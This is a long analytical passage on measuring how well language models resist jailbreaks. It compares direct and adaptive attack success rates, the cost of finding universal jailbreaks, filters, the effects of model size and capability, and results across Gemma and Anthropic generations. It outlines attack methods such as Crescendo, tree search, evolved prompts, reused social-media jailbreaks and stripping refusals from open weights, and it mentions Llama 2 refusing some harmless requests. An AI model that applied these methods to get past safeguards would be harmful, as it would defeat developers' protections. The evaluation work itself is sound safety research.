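The DeepSeek result is starker. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to nearly 100%, although Struppek and colleagues don't state how many requests they used or who judged the responses. None of the three disguises adapts to the model's responses. They took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, and the quickest needs only an ordinary user's access.

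Someone had written that quickest disguise for the previous release, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media. It worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Comparing the two releases' refusal rates on direct requests would not show that the newer one was vulnerable to a known attack on the older one.

Models can still differ widely in how often they comply when an attacker is limited to one fixed jailbreak. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models.

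The study by Nasr and colleagues uses the strongest attackers. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' effort to realistic levels, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out errors by the automatic judges. Most of the 12 defences they tested address prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as an email the model has to read, hijacks the model. This is a different problem from refusing a user's harmful request.

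Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly concern harmful requests from users. RPO adds a protective prompt that an algorithm has optimized against known attacks, and Circuit Breakers retrains the model on examples of attacks. On HarmBench requests, adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

Human attackers did even better. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every defence on a selected group of tasks, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The collective measure favours the human attackers, since only one of the hundreds of participants had to succeed.

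Feedback from the model seems to explain much of this advantage. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, over 90% of them without a particular model in mind. The eight models listed gave seriously harmful responses to between 8 and 67 of the prompts. The comparison is loose because Scale AI counted individual prompts and tested older models, but skilled writers who could not revise their prompts had much less success.

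### Effort as a measure

When an attack works almost every time, its success rate no longer separates well-defended systems from poorly defended ones. Several evaluators now fix a target success rate and report how much time or money an attacker needs to reach it.

They usually look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single disguise that works on most requests of a given kind. With tₖ(x) for request x in disguise k, the best universal score among K disguises is

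U(K) = max over k of (1/n) × [c(f(tₖ(x₁)), x₁) + … + c(f(tₖ(xₙ)), xₙ)]

Given the same disguises, U(K) can't exceed the adaptive score, ASR(K), because ASR(K) can count a different disguise's success on each request. If ten disguises each worked on a different tenth of the requests, U(K) would be 10% and ASR(K) would be 100%. A model with no known universal jailbreak may therefore still give harmful help to someone who works on one request at a time.

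The best-known evidence that jailbreaking is taking more effort comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. An expert took about 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later one required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

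The difference is large, but it comes from one evaluation of each system. The institute doesn't name the systems, so they may not be successive generations of one family. It has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Later results don't show a steady rise in the effort needed to jailbreak models. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Cyber requests may be harder to defend against than biological ones, so these times are not directly comparable with the earlier seven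 hours.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures an attacker's effort in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its software automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques and sends several hundred thousand prompts to the models. To count as universal, a jailbreak has to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
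|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber requests alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 240 among models available at the same time. Release date is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to break. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took only 15 minutes and a copied prompt to break, was released well after the system that took the UK institute seven hours.

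The $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol is best read as the price of defeating the model with known methods, and an expert might pay much less. The UK institute succeeded within hours, but its experts can invent new techniques, while FAR.AI's software only recombines known ones. OpenAI had also addressed the institute's specific attacks before release. FAR.AI describes its figures as assuming a low-effort attacker, and reports that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

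### Refusals and filters

Some of the added effort comes from filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model or what comes out. If a filter flags something, the user typically sees a stock refusal, which a tester can easily mistake for the model's own.

For a filter that checks responses, the share of harmful responses that reach the user is

ASR(system) = ASR(model) × share of harmful responses that the filter misses

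Suppose an older generation has no filter and gives harmful help on 1% of direct requests. A newer generation does so on 10%, but a filter catches 90% of those responses, so both systems score 1%. If users could download the weights and run the models without the filter, the newer one would score 10%. Adding a filter to an unchanged model will also improve its score, which could be mistaken for a change in what the model has learned to refuse.

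Filters also help explain why jailbreaking takes much more effort for some kinds of harmful request than for others. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer may build a monitoring model for only one category of harm. Other categories then depend on the model's own training. A direct-request score averaged over many categories would hide these differences.

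Researchers dispute how much protection filters give under attack. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. However, their search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would have little reason to show its users, and the attacks were prompt injections. The UK institute, by contrast, lists real-time monitoring, safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks among the measures behind the progress it observed. It doesn't separate their effects, so the 40-fold increase can't be credited to better refusals alone.

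Developers can also detect and ban users who keep sending harmful requests, which limits how many attempts a real attacker gets. Success rates measured without the threat of a ban don't account for this limit.

None of these outside measures works against someone who has the model's weights. That person can run a private copy without the filters and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't repair the copy afterwards. For an open-weight model, even a high score against adaptive attacks applies only to users who don't modify the model.

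### What direct tests are still good for

Direct tests take much less computation than adaptive attacks. The suffix search published with AdvBench runs for 500 steps of 512 queries each, a total of 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text. A direct test needs only one response per request, so a developer can run the whole set on every trial version of a model.

Tests with fixed prompts are easier to repeat. Two laboratories using the same prompts, settings and judge should get nearly the same score, even a year apart. The score from an adaptive attack depends on the attacker as well as the model. If a newer generation takes longer to break, it may have better safeguards, or the testers may have been less skilled or less lucky.

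Direct tests still catch basic failures. Across the 39 open-weight models in the MLCommons benchmark, the judge considered about a fifth of the responses to plain requests harmful. Even among the leading systems that the UK institute tests, some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak.

If a model gives harmful help on 30% of direct requests, an attacker who starts by simply asking will get harmful help on at least 30% of them. The direct rate is therefore a minimum for the rate under attack, but even a low direct rate doesn't limit how high the rate under attack can be.

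## Do larger models refuse more?

When a developer releases a model in several sizes, the larger versions sometimes refuse more direct harmful requests than the smaller ones, but not always. There is no clear trend with size across models from many developers either. However, at least among small models, those that score higher on tests of knowledge tend to give harmful help in response to a smaller share of these requests.

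These comparisons are easy to confuse because larger models usually have higher test scores. Developers also vary post-training from model to model, so models of different sizes rarely differ only in size.

### Sizes within one generation

Early evidence suggested that larger models were slightly better at resisting harmful requests. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues studied how well models of three sizes resisted people trying to get harmful output from them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes the correlation between size and robustness in that study as weak, and notes that three sizes are too few to identify a clear trend.

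Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between model size and ASR within families, in a comparison covering six families, four red-teaming methods and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The HarmBench paper also gives their results for direct requests alone, which are consistent with this. The table shows the ASR on 300 of the 400 text requests, leaving out the 100 that ask for copyrighted material.

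| Family | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 16.0% | 18.7% | 15.7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 24.3% | 24.3% | – |
| Vicuna | 31.7% | 23.3% | – |
| Koala | 51.0% | 36.3% | – |
| Orca 2 | 51.0% | 57.0% | – |

From the 7-billion-parameter version to the next size up, the rate rises in three families, falls in two and stays the same in one. Koala's rate changes the most, by about 15 points. Rates differ much more between families, ranging from 1% to 51% among the 7-billion-parameter models alone. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training data and methods matter far more than size.

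Four of these families are a weak test of size, because the larger model in each has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Llama 2 and Qwen are more informative because each covers a tenfold range of sizes. Refusal rates within each of these two families differ by at most 3 percentage points.

On copyright requests, by contrast, Qwen's ASR rises from 4% at 7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion and 26% at 72 billion. For these requests, the judge checks whether the response contains the protected text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models can't reproduce it. With the copyright requests included, Qwen's overall rate rises from 13.0% to 18.3%. The larger models were not more likely to help with malware or harassment, though the overall rate alone might suggest that they were.

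Refusal rates do rise strongly with model size in Qwen2.5, a later generation. Howe and colleagues sent StrongREJECT's requests to its chat versions and had GPT-4o judge whether each response answered the question. The refusal rate was 55.6% at 0.5 billion parameters and 98.1% at 14 billion. It had already passed 90% at 3 billion, so a comparison that starts at 7 billion, as HarmBench's does, would have missed most of the rise.

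Other families of small models are less consistent. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters, plus two larger ones for comparison, on 70 harmful questions. The responses were scored with the HarmBench judge. Of the 59 small models, 22 gave harmful responses to more than half of the direct requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests for three model lines.

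| Line | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 35.7% (0.6B) | 20.0% (14B) |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 75.7% (1.6B) | 18.6% (12B) |
| SmolLM | 48.6% (135M) | 71.4% (1.7B) |

With only 70 questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The Wilson intervals for the two Qwen3 models, about 25% to 47% and 12% to 31%, overlap. The StableLM difference is much too large for chance to explain, but the developer may have trained the two models differently.

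### Sizes across families

Wang, He and colleagues also looked for a trend across all 59 small models, which come from 15 families. They ran 12 tests on each model: the direct request and 11 attacks. To relate the results to size, they used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which ranks the models once by size and once by ASR and compares the two rankings. If no models are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

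where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model i. A ρ of +1 means that a larger model always has a higher ASR, and a ρ of −1 means that it always has a lower one. A value near 0 means that neither tendency dominates.

Model size and average ASR were not significantly correlated (ρ = +0.11), but an average over 12 tests can hide trends in individual ones. Larger models were more vulnerable to AutoDAN (ρ = +0.44), which mutates human-written jailbreaks, and to Andriushchenko and colleagues' adaptive attack (ρ = +0.50). Wang, He and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the long, elaborate prompts that disguise a harmful request, while a very small model loses track of the request.

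Pooling families also mixes the effect of size with that of post-training, which can change the results greatly even when size stays the same. The clearest case is in HarmBench, where Zephyr 7B and the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained with their own refusal method both start from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model. On the 200 self-contained requests, the direct-request ASR was 83.0% for Zephyr and 1.0% for the other model. This 82-point difference exceeds the largest difference between sizes in the tables above, which is 57 points, for StableLM.

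The 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM model gave harmful responses to 18.6% of direct requests after instruction tuning, and to 45.7% after a further round of preference optimisation. Wang, He and colleagues think the preference data may have rewarded helpfulness without including enough examples of refusal. In the first H2O-Danube model, also small, preference optimisation barely changed the rate, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the type of training.

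The same researchers compared three 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the written reasoning of larger models. One was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with little apparent attention to safety, and its ASR averaged 28.9% over the 12 tests. The developers of the other two added examples of reasoning about safety, and those models averaged 6.7% and 1.6%.

### Capability scores in place of size

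The pattern among the small models is much clearer when they are ranked by capability. Wang, He and colleagues found a correlation of −0.71 between a model's attack success rate (ASR) on direct requests and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to give harmful help less often.

One possible reason is that a model that understands language better is also better at recognizing harmful requests. Another is that developers who can afford to train a capable model can also pay for more safety training, which would produce the same correlation even if capability had no effect. Models trained on more text also had lower rates on direct requests (ρ = −0.49), which fits either explanation. Wang, He and colleagues caution that developers disclose too little about their training to support strict causal claims.

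The correlation changes sign for some attacks. Models with higher MMLU scores were more vulnerable to the adaptive attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues (ρ = +0.55) and to Crescendo (ρ = +0.54), which starts with a harmless conversation and gradually moves towards the harmful request. Crescendo works only if the model keeps track of the conversation.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of capability, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. It uses language models as attackers and tests whether the attacker's capability relative to the target's predicts attack success.

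The researchers first trained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, because a model that still refused harmful requests might decline to attack another. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets. Each attacker used four methods, including Crescendo and PAIR, on the first 50 requests in HarmBench. The attacker had up to 25 tries per request, and a single harmful response counted as success. Each pair's score was the attack success rate of its most successful method. All targets received Llama 2's system prompt.

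The capability measure was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores are shares between 0 and 1, and Panfilov and colleagues converted them with the logit function, which stretches out differences near the two ends of the scale:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's score. For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logit of the ASR:

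logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

Converting back to an ordinary percentage turns the line into an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

ASR = 1 / [1 + e^−(kδ + b)]

The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, the curve predicts that an attacker scoring 62% on MMLU-Pro, as the strongest one in the study did, will succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against an equally capable target, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

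The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on examples of attacks. Later Llama models are closer to the general trend. The researchers excluded these four models when they measured how well a target's capability predicts the highest ASR against it, and found that capability accounted for 83% of the variation among the rest. The exclusion is reasonable for describing typical current models, but it also removes the best evidence that safety training can outweigh capability.

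The study provides little evidence about direct requests. The shared system prompt kept the ASR on them low, which suppressed much of the difference between models that a direct test would measure. The researchers also had to use each target's MMLU-Pro score as a proxy for the strength of its defences, because developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do. The curve may therefore partly reflect heavy investment in safety by the developers of the most capable models.

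Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human attackers will succeed less often as models become more capable. They model a human attacker as scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and assume the attacks in the study remain representative. That assumption looks doubtful for experts such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, who can invent new methods.

The two studies appear to conflict. More capable targets were more vulnerable to Crescendo in one study, but less vulnerable in the other to a set of attacks that included Crescendo. The difference in the range of models probably explains much of this. Many of the 59 small models are too weak to follow a complicated attack, so some extra capability makes them easier to exploit. Most targets in the larger study could already follow the attacks, and extra capability may have helped them more with recognizing what the attacker wanted.

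### Willingness and ability

A model has to do two things to give harmful help: it must not refuse, and its response must contain something harmful that the user could apply. With a judge that counts only usable help,

ASR = share of requests not refused × share of those responses with usable harmful content

A model's refusal rate measures its willingness to answer harmful requests, while the quality of the answers it does give measures its ability. Larger models may well refuse more and also write better answers when they don't refuse, and these two effects work against each other.

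Suppose that a small model fails to refuse 40% of direct requests, but only 10% of its answers are any use. A large model fails to refuse just 8%, but 60% of its answers are usable:

Small model: 40% × 10% = 4.0%

Large model: 8% × 60% = 4.8%

The refusal rate rises from 60% to 92%, but the ASR is slightly higher for the large model. Given 400 requests, the small model would produce about 16 usable harmful responses and the large model about 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ASR falls with size only if willingness falls by a larger factor than ability grows. Here willingness falls by a factor of 5 and ability grows by a factor of 6.

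These numbers are invented, but small models do often give poor answers. Wang, He and colleagues took responses that the HarmBench judge had counted as harmful and measured how repetitive they were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the less robust families scored above 0.4, and the Dolly model scored 0.8, while the two larger comparison models scored below 0.05. In one of these responses, a TinyLlama model answered a request for ways to injure people by repeating generic phrases about sharp objects, and gave no specific method.

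A model can seem secure under attack because its ability is low. The smallest MobiLlama model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had evidently not learned to refuse, since it gave harmful responses to 52.9% of direct requests. Yet its rate under the Crescendo attack was only 1.4%. Wang, He and colleagues found that the model families most resistant to complex attacks also gave the responses least relevant to the harmful goal.

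Ability may also help explain why two studies disagree about Qwen2.5. When Howe and colleagues tested the models on StrongREJECT, the smallest failed to refuse 44.4% of requests, and the model with 3 billion parameters failed to refuse less than 10%. Wang, He and colleagues found almost no difference between the same two models, which gave harmful responses to 12.9% and 14.3% of direct requests. If the smallest model often answers without saying anything harmful, its refusal rate will be low even though its ASR is also fairly low. But the two studies used different requests, which could also explain the disagreement.

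A model's ability affects its score more under some judges than others. The HarmBench judge counts attempts to comply even when they fail, which removes much of the effect of ability, except on the copyright requests, where Qwen's ASR rose with size. Ability affects StrongREJECT's scores more, because they depend on how specific and convincing an answer is. Two testers using different judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about size from the same responses.

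### Has anyone isolated the effect of size?

None of these studies isolates the effect of size on how often chat models refuse. That would require comparing models of different sizes with the same pretraining data and post-training, and developers seldom publish enough detail to confirm that their models were trained the same way.

Howe and colleagues came closest, although most of their experiments concern classifiers rather than chat models. They used Pythia, a family of ten models that share an architecture and about 300 billion tokens of public pretraining data. They turned each model into a classifier for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked it by adding a short string of text meant to change its answer. None of these classifiers had safety training.

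Among models pretrained on the same data, larger models were more robust to attack on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

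The researchers then trained the classifiers on examples of attacks, using the same procedure for every size. The larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round takes more computation in a larger model, and they needed more computation overall to reach the same level.

Howe and colleagues believe this explains the trend in Qwen2.5's chat versions, which have had safety training. If a large model learns more from the same examples of refusal, refusal rates will rise with size even though size has no effect by itself. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from classifiers learning to resist strings of text, which is quite different from learning to refuse a plainly worded request for malware. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen developers trained the larger versions more thoroughly.

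A direct test would start with base models that differ only in size, as Pythia's do. Researchers would train each model on the same examples of refusals and helpful answers, repeating the training several times to measure chance variation. They would then send each model newly written direct harmful requests, along with harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If refusal rates on the harmful requests rose with size, larger models would be learning more from the same examples.

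The experiment would need a second version that gives models of every size the same amount of computation instead of the same number of examples. The classifier results suggest that larger models could do better in one version and worse in the other. Someone who asks whether size improves refusals therefore has to decide whether to hold computation or the number of examples constant.

To separate ability from willingness, researchers could remove the refusals from a copy of each model, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers, and count its usable responses. Panfilov and colleagues considered giving all their targets the same safety training, but rejected this as too expensive and unrepresentative of how developers work. Doing it with one family of small models, such as Pythia, would cost far less. But Pythia's largest model has only about 12 billion parameters, and the family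 is much less capable than newer ones, so the results might not apply to the largest current systems.

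## How large are the gaps between generations?

To find out whether the gap between two generations shrinks or grows under attack, a tester has to measure both generations on direct requests and under attack, using the same requests, judge and attacker. Few published studies do this. The closest covers Google's Gemma models, where the largest gap grows under attack. A study of three Anthropic models found a gap that shrinks as the attack becomes more adaptive, but it has no direct-request test as a baseline. Developers' own scores mostly show small differences between successive releases.

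The size of a gap also depends on how it is calculated. If A is the less safe generation and B the safer one, then

difference = ASR(A) − ASR(B)

ratio = ASR(A) / ASR(B)

The difference and the ratio between two generations' compliance rates can move in opposite directions. If rates of 2% and 1% on direct requests rise to 30% and 20% under attack, the difference grows from 1 percentage point to 10, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. When both generations start near zero, an effective attack will usually widen the difference, because the difference on direct requests could only be small. The difference better shows how many more requests an attacker gets answered, but a change in the gap is more convincing when both measures agree.

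### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested one model from each of four Gemma generations, released between 2024 and 2026. The figures here come from its second version, dated November 2026.

Mitra first gave each model HarmBench's 400 text requests unaltered. A search program called MAP-Elites then developed attacks against that model by changing and recombining prompts. It kept the highest-scoring attack for each combination of strategy (such as role-play), encoding (such as a simple cipher, or none) and kind of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds, each time for 200 rounds of 50 prompts.

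Llama 3.1 8B judged every response. An attack counted as successful if the judge found that the response was not a refusal and contained harmful content.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR, evolved attacks (mean of three runs) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Non-refusal rate, evolved attacks | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

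From these rates, the gaps between pairs of generations are as follows.

| Pair | Difference, direct | Difference, evolved | Ratio, direct | Ratio, evolved | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 points | 2 points | 1.0 | 1.1 | Similar |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | 6 points | 15 points | 2.2 | 1.8 | Larger difference, smaller ratio |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 7 points | 21 points | 2.5 | 2.7 | Larger difference, similar ratio |
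| Gemma 2 and 4 | 1 point | 7 points | 1.1 | 1.5 | Possibly larger |

The gap between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 is three times as large in percentage points under attack as on direct requests, but the ratio between their rates is roughly the same. Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 are almost level on direct requests and 7 points apart under attack. That 7-point difference could be due to chance, because Gemma 2's three runs ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%.

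The 400 direct requests in Mitra's study were enough to show that Gemma 3 does worse than Gemma 4. The Wilson intervals for the failure rates on these requests are roughly 9% to 15% for Gemma 3 and 3% to 7% for Gemma 4. This contradicts Mitra's argument that static benchmarks would have missed the rise in Gemma 3 and the recovery in Gemma 4. The direct requests also correctly indicate which model fails more under attack, though they are a poor guide to how often either one does.

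Replaying attacks on other generations gives a much smaller gap. Mitra sent the attacks evolved against each model to the others unchanged, as static attacks. They succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% against Gemma 4. Direct requests succeeded more often against both models. A developer who tested a new release only with jailbreaks collected from the old one would therefore see a gap of 2 to 5 points, and very low success rates for both models.

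#### What the evolved rate counts

The direct rate is a share of requests, but the evolved rate is a share of cells in the grid, which has 36 combinations of strategy and encoding for each of seven kinds of harm. The evolved rate also differs from the adaptive ASR defined earlier, where a request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

Changing the denominator from direct requests to grid cells can raise or lower the evolved rate. A cell can be filled with whichever request of its kind is easiest to get answered, which raises the rate. But a cell for an encoding that the model can't read will probably stay unsuccessful, which lowers it. The mix of harms also changes, since copyright makes up a quarter of the direct requests but only about a seventh of the grid.

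These problems matter less for comparing the models under attack, because Mitra applied the same procedure to all four. But the claim that the gap grew from 7 points to 21 depends on comparing the evolved rates with the direct ones, and part of that growth could come from the change in what is counted.

A few kinds of harm account for most of the gap.

| Kind of harm | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
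|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

With each kind of request weighted equally, cybercrime accounts for a little over half of the difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Gemma 4 has the higher average on copyright, but nearly all of that average comes from one lucky search against it. The three runs gave 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

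#### How firm the Gemma result is

Every Gemma 3 run had a higher attack success rate than every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run. But with only three runs per model, the difference between two models can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and 2 of them (the observed division and its reverse) separate the groups this completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. The first version of the study reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra now attributes to a software error.

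The judge is a more serious weakness. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, check 52 responses to the highest-scoring attacks. The smaller judge had classified 46 of them as harmful, and the larger one classified 34 of those 46 the same way. Agreement on harm was weak, with a kappa of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smaller judge had classified few of the responses as harmless, which tends to lower kappa. The two judges' classifications of whether a response was a refusal almost always matched.

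The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 cybercrime responses, but 6 of 9 on misinformation and 5 of 10 on copyright. Gemma 4's remaining failures are mostly in misinformation and copyright, so false alarms probably inflate its rate by a larger proportion than Gemma 3's. If these confirmation rates held for all flagged responses, the corrected rates would be about 25% for Gemma 3 and 7% for Gemma 4, a difference of 18 points. This rough estimate rests on very few responses and doesn't account for any harm the first judge missed. Still, it suggests that false alarms did not create the gap.

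The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success when it reported attack success rate (ASR). Its rates were two to three times as high as the current ones, and it reported 100% for copyright in all four generations. Anyone who cites that version will report a 35-point gap between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, which is the difference between their non-refusal rates (68.7% and 33.9%). The four generations rank in the same order under the original and current counting rules.

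The study also can't separate the effect of generation from that of size, because it has one model per generation and the Gemma 4 model has about 2.6 times as many parameters as the Gemma 3 model. Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest rate, so image input alone can't explain Gemma 3's result. A change in Google's training data or post-training could have had the same effect. Later Llama models were also easier to attack than the early ones, which resisted attacks unusually well for their capability.

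### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five judge models from five companies reviewed every apparent success, and a response counted as harmful only if at least four of them agreed.

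Franco ran two of the attacks against all three models. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model writes an appeal that, for example, invokes authority or a hypothetical situation. In tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of the prompt, scores the target's replies, drops the weakest versions and develops the rest, for up to three rounds. Franco also ran six static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, against the two older models.

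| ASR | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, averaged | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The gap between Fable 5 and its successor shrinks from 7.2 points under persuasion to 3.7 under tree search, the more adaptive attack, and the ratio falls from 18 to 1.7. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 grows slightly, from 2.6 points to 3.5, while the ratio falls from 7.1 to 1.7.

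The figures show that a gap can shrink when an attacker gains feedback and more attempts, but neither result shows what happens to a gap on direct requests. One-shot persuasion is already an attack, so a model could refuse all 7,826 requests when they are worded plainly and still comply with the persuasive versions. Franco reports no run with plain requests, and the static disguises are no substitute for one.

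These comparisons also differ in how well they isolate a change of generation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the upgrade to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 belong to different lines. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are successive releases of one line, but Franco tested them with different attackers.

#### Counting only the answered prompts

The three models differ greatly in how often they respond. Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that drew a response.

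| ASR among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The three models are now close together under tree search but still far apart under persuasion. Franco concludes that they differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and that most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes from Fable 5 answering less often.

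The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a is the share of attempts that draw a response and q is the success rate among those,

ASR = a × q

so the ratio between two models' ASRs is the ratio of their values of a, multiplied by the ratio of their values of q. The published rates imply the value of a for each attack. Under tree search, for instance, it is 5.02/9.74, or about 52%, for Fable 5, and about 84% for Opus 4.8.

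| Comparison with Fable 5 | Ratio of ASRs | Part from answering more often | Part from failing more often when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, tree search | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Opus 4.8, persuasion | 7.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Fable 5.1, tree search | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fable 5.1, persuasion | 18 | 1.3 | 14 |

This locates the difference, but Franco counts any non-empty response as "answered", including a polite refusal. The conditional rates therefore exclude only attempts that returned no text, and they don't show how often the models cause harm when they comply.

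It is unclear why so many attempts returned nothing, and Franco does not trace the cause. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that block risky cybersecurity exchanges, as they did for Fable 5. A blocked exchange might reach the tester as an empty response. If so, a separate filter caused part of what Franco treats as the model's unwillingness to answer.

Each model's conditional rate also covers only the attempts that model answered. Fable 5 may have answered a milder half of the requests, while Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of them. Franco describes the persuasion result as a difference among prompts that all the models answered, but the calculation doesn't restrict the data to those prompts. Restricting it would make the comparison much fairer. For tree search, one attempt is an entire search with many replies, and the study doesn't specify which of them has to contain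 text.

The larger objection is that an empty response protects as well as a written refusal, since the attacker gets nothing harmful from either. The unconditional rates are therefore the right measure of how often these attacks succeed against the system as tested, and by that measure Fable 5 is clearly safer than Opus 4.8 under tree search.

The conditional rate is more useful for estimating what would happen if the empty responses stopped, perhaps because Anthropic relaxed a filter or an attacker found a way around it. For tree search on Fable 5, that rate is 9.7%, which assumes that the unanswered attempts, about 48% of the total, would have succeeded as often as the answered ones. If none of them would have succeeded, the overall success rate would stay at 5%, and if all of them would have, it would be above 53%.

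#### The change of attacker

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with a newer attacker model. Qwen3-32B wrote the earlier attacks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1, both with their refusals removed. A better attacker would raise Fable 5.1's rates even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

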